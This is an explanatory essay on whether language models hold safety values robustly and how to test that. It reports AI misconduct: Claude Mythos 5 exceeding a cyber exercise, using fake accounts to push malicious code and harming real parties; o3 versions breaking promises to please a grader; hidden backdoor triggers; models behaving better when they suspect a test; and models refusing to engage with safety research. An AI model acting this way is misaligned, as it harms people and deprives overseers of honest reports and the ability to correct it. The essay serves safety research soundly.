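Training on maths or code can weaken safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights before and after extra training in reasoning. The share of 313 harmful requests that the models answered unsafely rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%.

In 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained an excuse that the user had not given. For example, the model assumed that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They searched the training data of one of the models, only about 1,000 reasoning examples, and found none of the common excuses.

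The models could still recognise harmful requests. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal before excusing it. When the researchers asked directly whether a request was safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, though the question itself draws attention to safety.

Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses had an effect. Whenever one model wrote an excuse, they had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, then compared the model's internal state with each version. The excuses raised a measure of willingness to comply and lowered a measure of how harmful the request seemed, while the rewritten sentences barely changed either. When they artificially raised perceived harm after an excuse, many refusals returned.

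Supporters of the shallow view can fairly say that the models recognised the harm and complied anyway, much as DeepSeek R1 did in Millière's tests. But people also talk themselves into things they know are wrong, and the models' excuses seem to have worked by making the harm look smaller. Another possible cause is that the original safety training contained few replies that began with long reasoning, so it didn't cover the situation in which the new models had to decide whether to comply.

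Yong and Bach remedied this by adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did just as well at maths and science. The training had mostly taught the model not to act on excuses, and about 37% of its safe answers still came after reasoning that contained them.

### Narrow data that changes the whole character

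Narrow training can change a model's behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code turned malicious in other areas too, which they called emergent misalignment. This suggests that a model's values are not a list of separate habits. If they were, training a model to give bad advice about cars should affect only its advice about cars.

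*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice.

OpenAI researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became broadly misaligned to a similar degree. So this kind of fine-tuning does more than remove safety training.

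They then looked for the change inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into patterns called features, many of which people can interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, the one that controlled the misalignment most strongly was typically active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open models, where bad data also weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant.

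These results suggest that a model's values are linked to one another, as the persona selection model predicts. However, Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written stories about villains did not reliably cause broad misalignment, while training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. Apparently, a model changes more when its training data shows the assistant itself behaving badly than when it describes a villain doing so.

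The links also help with repair. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its malicious answers, and the same number of examples of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so its general character had recovered further than its specific habit of writing insecure code. Some misalignment may also have survived undetected, since Dubiński and colleagues found that certain cues could bring it back after a model had passed the standard tests.

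Fine-tuning can affect safe behaviours unevenly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, safety fell more for some requests, such as those involving fraud and malware, than for others. Inoculation prompting can also let a model learn to write insecure code without most of the malice that this training can otherwise cause. Values seem to change together when the training data is evidence about character, and less so when it only weakens the habit of refusing.

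If pretraining builds the characters and later training mainly chooses between them, that would explain both why safety behaviour returns quickly and why narrow misconduct spreads. The quick return suggests that the model's values survive fine-tuning, while the spread suggests that they are easily lost. Building a decent character takes an enormous amount of text, but switching to it or away from it takes very little. On this account, a model can have a rich and coherent set of values, and "shallow" is accurate only as a description of how easily those values change.

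### Resistance to tampering and good values

Whether a model has a trait now is a separate question from how well that trait would survive further training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) shows this for mathematics. One copy of a model was trained on 579 worked solutions, seeing each about eight times, while another saw 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of new problems. After ordinary training on everyday instructions, the first copy dropped to 86.0% and the second stayed at 94.8%.

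A third copy worked on the same 579 problems but saw a new solution each time, and it also kept its score. Repeating the same texts had therefore made the first copy fragile, although it was just as good at mathematics when that training ended. In a harsher test, the first copy's score fell to 59.3%, and 160 examples of reasoning reversed almost all of the loss. If values work in the same way, two models could be equally decent today and differ only in how later training would change them.

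A brain injury can make a considerate person cruel without showing that their earlier consideration was fake. Harmful fine-tuning is more like such an injury than like an argument or a temptation, because it changes the model's weights without giving the model anything to accept or reject. Losing safety behaviour after harmless training is harder to explain this way, since learning to summarize dialogues should not weaken anyone's principles.

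A trait can also be durable and bad. Maiya and colleagues' method made a malicious persona as durable as a loving one. A model that resisted all further training would be dangerous if its developer had made a mistake, because nobody could correct it. Developers want a model that keeps its values through ordinary changes but still lets the right people revise them.

Tampering matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can retrain them. A company that keeps the weights private can refuse harmful training data and test each customer's fine-tuned version before use. But these tests can miss harmful behaviour that appears only with a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful replies to 4.2% of their test instructions, but to 63.3% when the same instructions included the trigger.

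## What would show that a model holds its values robustly

Passing a safety test shows only that a model behaves safely under the conditions of that test, as the hidden trigger in Qi and colleagues' model illustrates. Evidence of robust values therefore has to come from several tests that challenge the model's safe behaviour in different ways.

### Five tests and their limits

| The model behaves safely | A pass rules out | A pass leaves open |
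|---|---|---|
| without reminders | that the safe behaviour depends on the wording of a prompt | whether something else in the scenario worked as a reminder |
| in unfamiliar situations | that the model learned only the cases in its training | whether the situations were really new to it |
| at a cost to its assigned goal | that it is safe only when safety is free | whether a higher cost would change its behaviour |
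| under long pressure | that the safe behaviour wears off within that time | whether another kind of pressure would work |
| after unrelated training | that a small change to the weights removes the behaviour | whether the values are good ones |

An average over these tests can mislead. A model that scores 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 40% averages 86%, yet in one of the five conditions it is unsafe most of the time. A claim of robustness is about the worst condition:

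robustness = min over conditions c of P(safe | x, c; w), averaged over the requests x

Testers also need to combine the conditions. A model might behave safely when it has no reminder, and when behaving safely means giving up its goal, but behave unsafely when both are true at once. Five conditions that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, so testers would have to choose the ones most likely to occur in use.

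Removing reminders is the easiest test to arrange, and the reminder effect measures how much the model's behaviour changes. Testing a model in unfamiliar situations is harder, because outsiders rarely know what the developer trained it on. The developer can hold back whole kinds of situation, for example by training on conflicts in medicine and law and testing on conflicts in farming. This matters because good behaviour in familiar situations may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in tests that resembled its training, but it misbehaved more in situations further from it.

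Asking a model about its values can't replace observing its behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into more than 2,200 situations in which a user had to choose between two actions. Across 25 models, the values a model claimed were poor predictors of the advice it gave. For instance, models often agreed that one should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive choice.

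Many safety tests are also too easy to pass, because a chat assistant that refuses a harmful request usually has no other task that the refusal would ruin. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a task it could pursue by harmful means. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code.

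Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents partly to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A good test would increase, in steps, how much the model loses by behaving safely. Suppose a model behaves safely 99% of the time when it would lose nothing, 95% when it would lose a tenth of its score and 50% when it would fail the task completely. A tester who tried only the first two conditions would think that the potential loss barely affects the model's behaviour.

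Testers should vary the kind of prolonged pressure as well as its length, since a user who keeps asking, a user who grows attached and a context full of bad examples may each affect a model differently. A pass is easiest to misread when the test is whether values survive training, because harmful traits can survive it too. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave models hidden harmful behaviour and then put them through safety training. The behaviour could survive, most persistently in the largest models, and some of the training taught the models to hide it.

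### Pressure, release and recovery

Zare, who applies Aristotle's account of character to AI, also proposes testing what a model does after the pressure ends. On this account, a model with a settled disposition should return to it after being pushed away.

In this test, experimenters use a method such as steering to push the model's activations away from their usual range for a while, then stop. They measure how far the safe behaviour returns in contexts that don't repeat the original prompt or any cue that good behaviour will earn a reward. They do the same with a control that behaved identically on ordinary tests but for a different reason. The control's behaviour might come from a prompt instead of training, or from training on signs of being evaluated instead of on the reasons for behaving well.

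The push has to last because any system drifts back after a brief one. The control is needed because a model could recover through something both versions share, such as the ordinary assistant persona underneath. If both recover equally well, the test hasn't distinguished them, which Zare counts as informative. The paper reports no results, so the following example of a clear result is invented.

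Suppose two copies of a model each reply safely to 96% of requests in an ordinary safety test, one because of its training and the other because of a system prompt. Experimenters apply pressure to each copy until its rate of safe replies falls to 40%, then stop.

| Safe replies (invented figures) | Trained copy | Prompted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety test | 96% | 96% |
| End of the pressure | 40% | 40% |
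| One turn after release | 60% | 42% |
| Five turns after release | 90% | 48% |

Both copies start 56 points below their normal rate. If each turn closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, then

gap after t turns = 56 × rᵗ

with r at about 0.64 for the trained copy and 0.97 for the prompted one. The trained copy makes up 36% of its remaining loss with each turn, and the prompted copy makes up 3%. With 200 conversations for each copy, the 42-point difference at the fifth turn would have a margin of error of about 8 points. An ordinary safety test would miss this difference completely, but anyone talking to the prompted copy after a bad stretch of conversation would notice it.

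Zare's description leaves unclear whether the control's prompt should stay at the top of the context after the release. If experimenters delete it, the prompted copy loses the source of its safe behaviour and would do badly even if nobody had pushed it. The test would then measure little more than the effect of removing a system prompt. Leaving the prompt in place without repeating it is fairer. A control that learned from signs of evaluation avoids this problem, because it has no prompt to delete.

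When the push ends, its effects remain mainly in the text that the model wrote under pressure (and in stored calculations, which experimenters can clear). A model that recovers has therefore stopped following its own recent bad replies, which the models in Luthra's experiment failed to do. Zare accepts that describing a model as returning to a stable state is largely figurative until the model has lasting memory and something at stake for itself.

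Recovery is evidence only of stability, so testers have to judge separately whether the behaviour that the model returns to is good.

### When the test works as a reminder

A model might pass all five tests because it recognizes them as tests. Suppose a robust model passes all five 95% of the time, and a shallow one has an independent 50% chance of passing each. The shallow model then passes all five about 3% of the time, so five passes multiply the odds that a model is robust by about 30. But if half of all shallow models recognize tests and behave well whenever they do, shallow models as a group pass all five about 52% of the time, and five passes multiply the odds by less than 2.

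Evaluation awareness is the main difficulty in testing values. A scenario that looks like a test suggests to the model that somebody is judging it, which can act as a reminder even if the tester has removed every instruction about safety.

In UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, and a model can believe it is in a test without changing its behaviour. But so high a figure makes it hard to find out whether the behaviour changed. If q is the share of cases where a model suspects a test, the measured rate of safe behaviour is

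q · s₁ + (1 − q) · s₀

where s₁ is the rate when it suspects a test and s₀ the rate when it doesn't. Suppose s₁ is 99% and s₀ is 60%. With q at 96%, testers would measure about 97%. If the model suspected a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations, its rate there would be about 62%. The testers could try to estimate s₀ directly, but 500 runs would include only about 20 without suspicion, for a margin of error of about 21 points. Those 20 might also be unusual in other ways.

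The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model thinks it is being tested. Test results for such a model would hold even if it recognized every test. Anthropic examined internal readouts from its audits of Mythos 5.2 and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

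In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a scenario that tempts them to cheat on a task, with and without an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line contains no rule and doesn't mention cheating, so the newer model was probably responding to being told that its behaviour was being measured. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used only the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier tests.

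Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The excuse is more understandable in the incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where Claude models gained access to real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

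Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that convinces itself its victims are unreal could do so outside a test too. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have caused it. According to XenoSpectrum, the two organizations closest to the July incident disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the evaluation.

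Testers can try to make their scenarios look more like ordinary use, and UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployments. But sometimes a model is so aware of being tested that the result is hardly worth interpreting. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which evaluates models, found no egregious misalignment in early versions, but the model mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo drew little from the result.

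### Following the grader or the user

Another approach is to change what a model believes without putting anything in its context. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test what a model had learned from reinforcement learning. The model might have learned to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader (the program that scores its replies) rewards. A model would behave the same way in either case as long as the grader rewards what people want.

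To separate them, the researchers made the model believe that the grader and another party wanted different things. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and R is the rate at which a copy uses it, the measure is

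Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

where the logit of a rate p is log[p/(1 − p)]. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model had no example to copy. The researchers avoided putting the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might treat them as a test. This happened in some trials that did use prompts, where one model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that.

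They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the conflict was between two of those three, the results changed comparatively little across versions.

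The same thing happened with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Broke the promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference, in points |
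|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. A second task, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The late version's honesty depended on a belief about what would earn a reward, so its 9% alone doesn't show that the model was fairly honest.

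This complicates the idea that a value is internalized if the model acts on it without a reminder. The model's belief that the grader rewarded honesty was in its weights, so the model could act honestly with nothing in its context about honesty. It would pass a reminder-free test for as long as it held that belief, which served as a reminder that ablating the system prompt can't remove.

The results don't show that released models are like this. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and chose versions without safety training. The documents may also have had side effects. In the early version, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more likely to take it into account. A finding that a model does not follow the grader would also be hard to trust,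 because the documents might have failed to change the model's beliefs.

The researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and the method usually identified which was which. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also followed the grader more than the original models did. In one of them, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points.

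### Evidence from inside the model

Testers would depend less on disguising their tests if they could tell from a model's internal state what it was responding to. They could check whether a model that kept its promise was representing the promise, the supervisor or the grader. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access because a deceptive model that is aware of being evaluated could look harmless in tests and act differently in use.

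One tool translates activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an internal state h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone:

h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to carry information about the original state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't mention it, and other methods supported these findings.

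However, the training never directly rewards a description for being true or readable, so a description could help rebuild the state and still mislead a reader. This is one reason to check the descriptions against other evidence, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

Finding an internal pattern that looks like honesty isn't enough either, because, as Zare points out, it might not affect what the model does, or might do so only in familiar contexts. Changing the pattern and seeing whether behaviour changes gives stronger evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5. When experimenters weakened the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

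*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into uses like these than into a full account of how models work. Such an account has proved difficult, while the need for internal evidence is growing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written output reveals less about how it reached an answer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

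Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text to monitor models in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Even a fairly accurate detector can be a poor basis for judging a model. Suppose 1 in 100 replies comes from a hidden wish to please the grader, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. Only about 15% of the replies it flags would be real cases. To measure the detector's accuracy, researchers would also need to know which replies were real cases, and they usually know this only for models they have deliberately trained to misbehave.

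Internal evidence is most useful alongside tests of behaviour. If a model passes a test without reminders, the pass is stronger evidence of robust values when the model's internal state shows no sign that it suspects a test. If it does show such a sign, testers should change the scenario and try again.

### The cost of values that nobody can shift

A model that passed every one of these tests would also be hard to correct. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training left a serious mistake in its values, which the developer later tries to fix. If the values are good, suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody tries to corrupt them. Let ρ be the chance that an attempt to change the model fails, whoever makes it. The chance of ending up with bad values is

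0.9 × 0.05 × (1 − ρ) + 0.1 × ρ

The chance of failure is 4.5% if every attempt to change the model's values succeeds and 10% if every attempt fails, so resistance does more harm than good. If the weights are public and the chance of tampering is 60%, the figures are 54% and 10%, so resistance does more good than harm. The example uses invented numbers and treats both kinds of failure as equally bad, but it illustrates why choosing the right amount of resistance requires estimating how likely the values are to be wrong.

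Ideally, how strongly a model resisted a change to its values would depend on who was trying to make it. In a conversation this is possible in principle, because the model can consider whether a request comes from its developer or from a user pretending to be one. During training it is much harder, because the model's weights are updated the same way regardless of who chose the data or why.

Testers could therefore add a case in which the right response is to give way. An authorized developer changes a rule that the model has been following, and in a matching case somebody forges the same message. The useful measure is

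P(accepts the change | authorized) − P(accepts the change | forged)

A model that accepts every change scores zero, and so does one that accepts none.

Strong values can hinder correction even when a model is open about them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the research. Researchers can see an open refusal and do the work another way, but that would be harder if they depended on the model's help to study or repair its successors.

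Zare would like future agents with lasting memory to develop dispositions that are "stable but revisable", and suggests testing whether an agent can revise a commitment whose consequences conflict with its higher values. That ability would help the agent correct a mistaken rule that conflicts with those values. But if the higher values are mistaken, the agent would use them to judge any proposed correction and would probably reject the one it needed.
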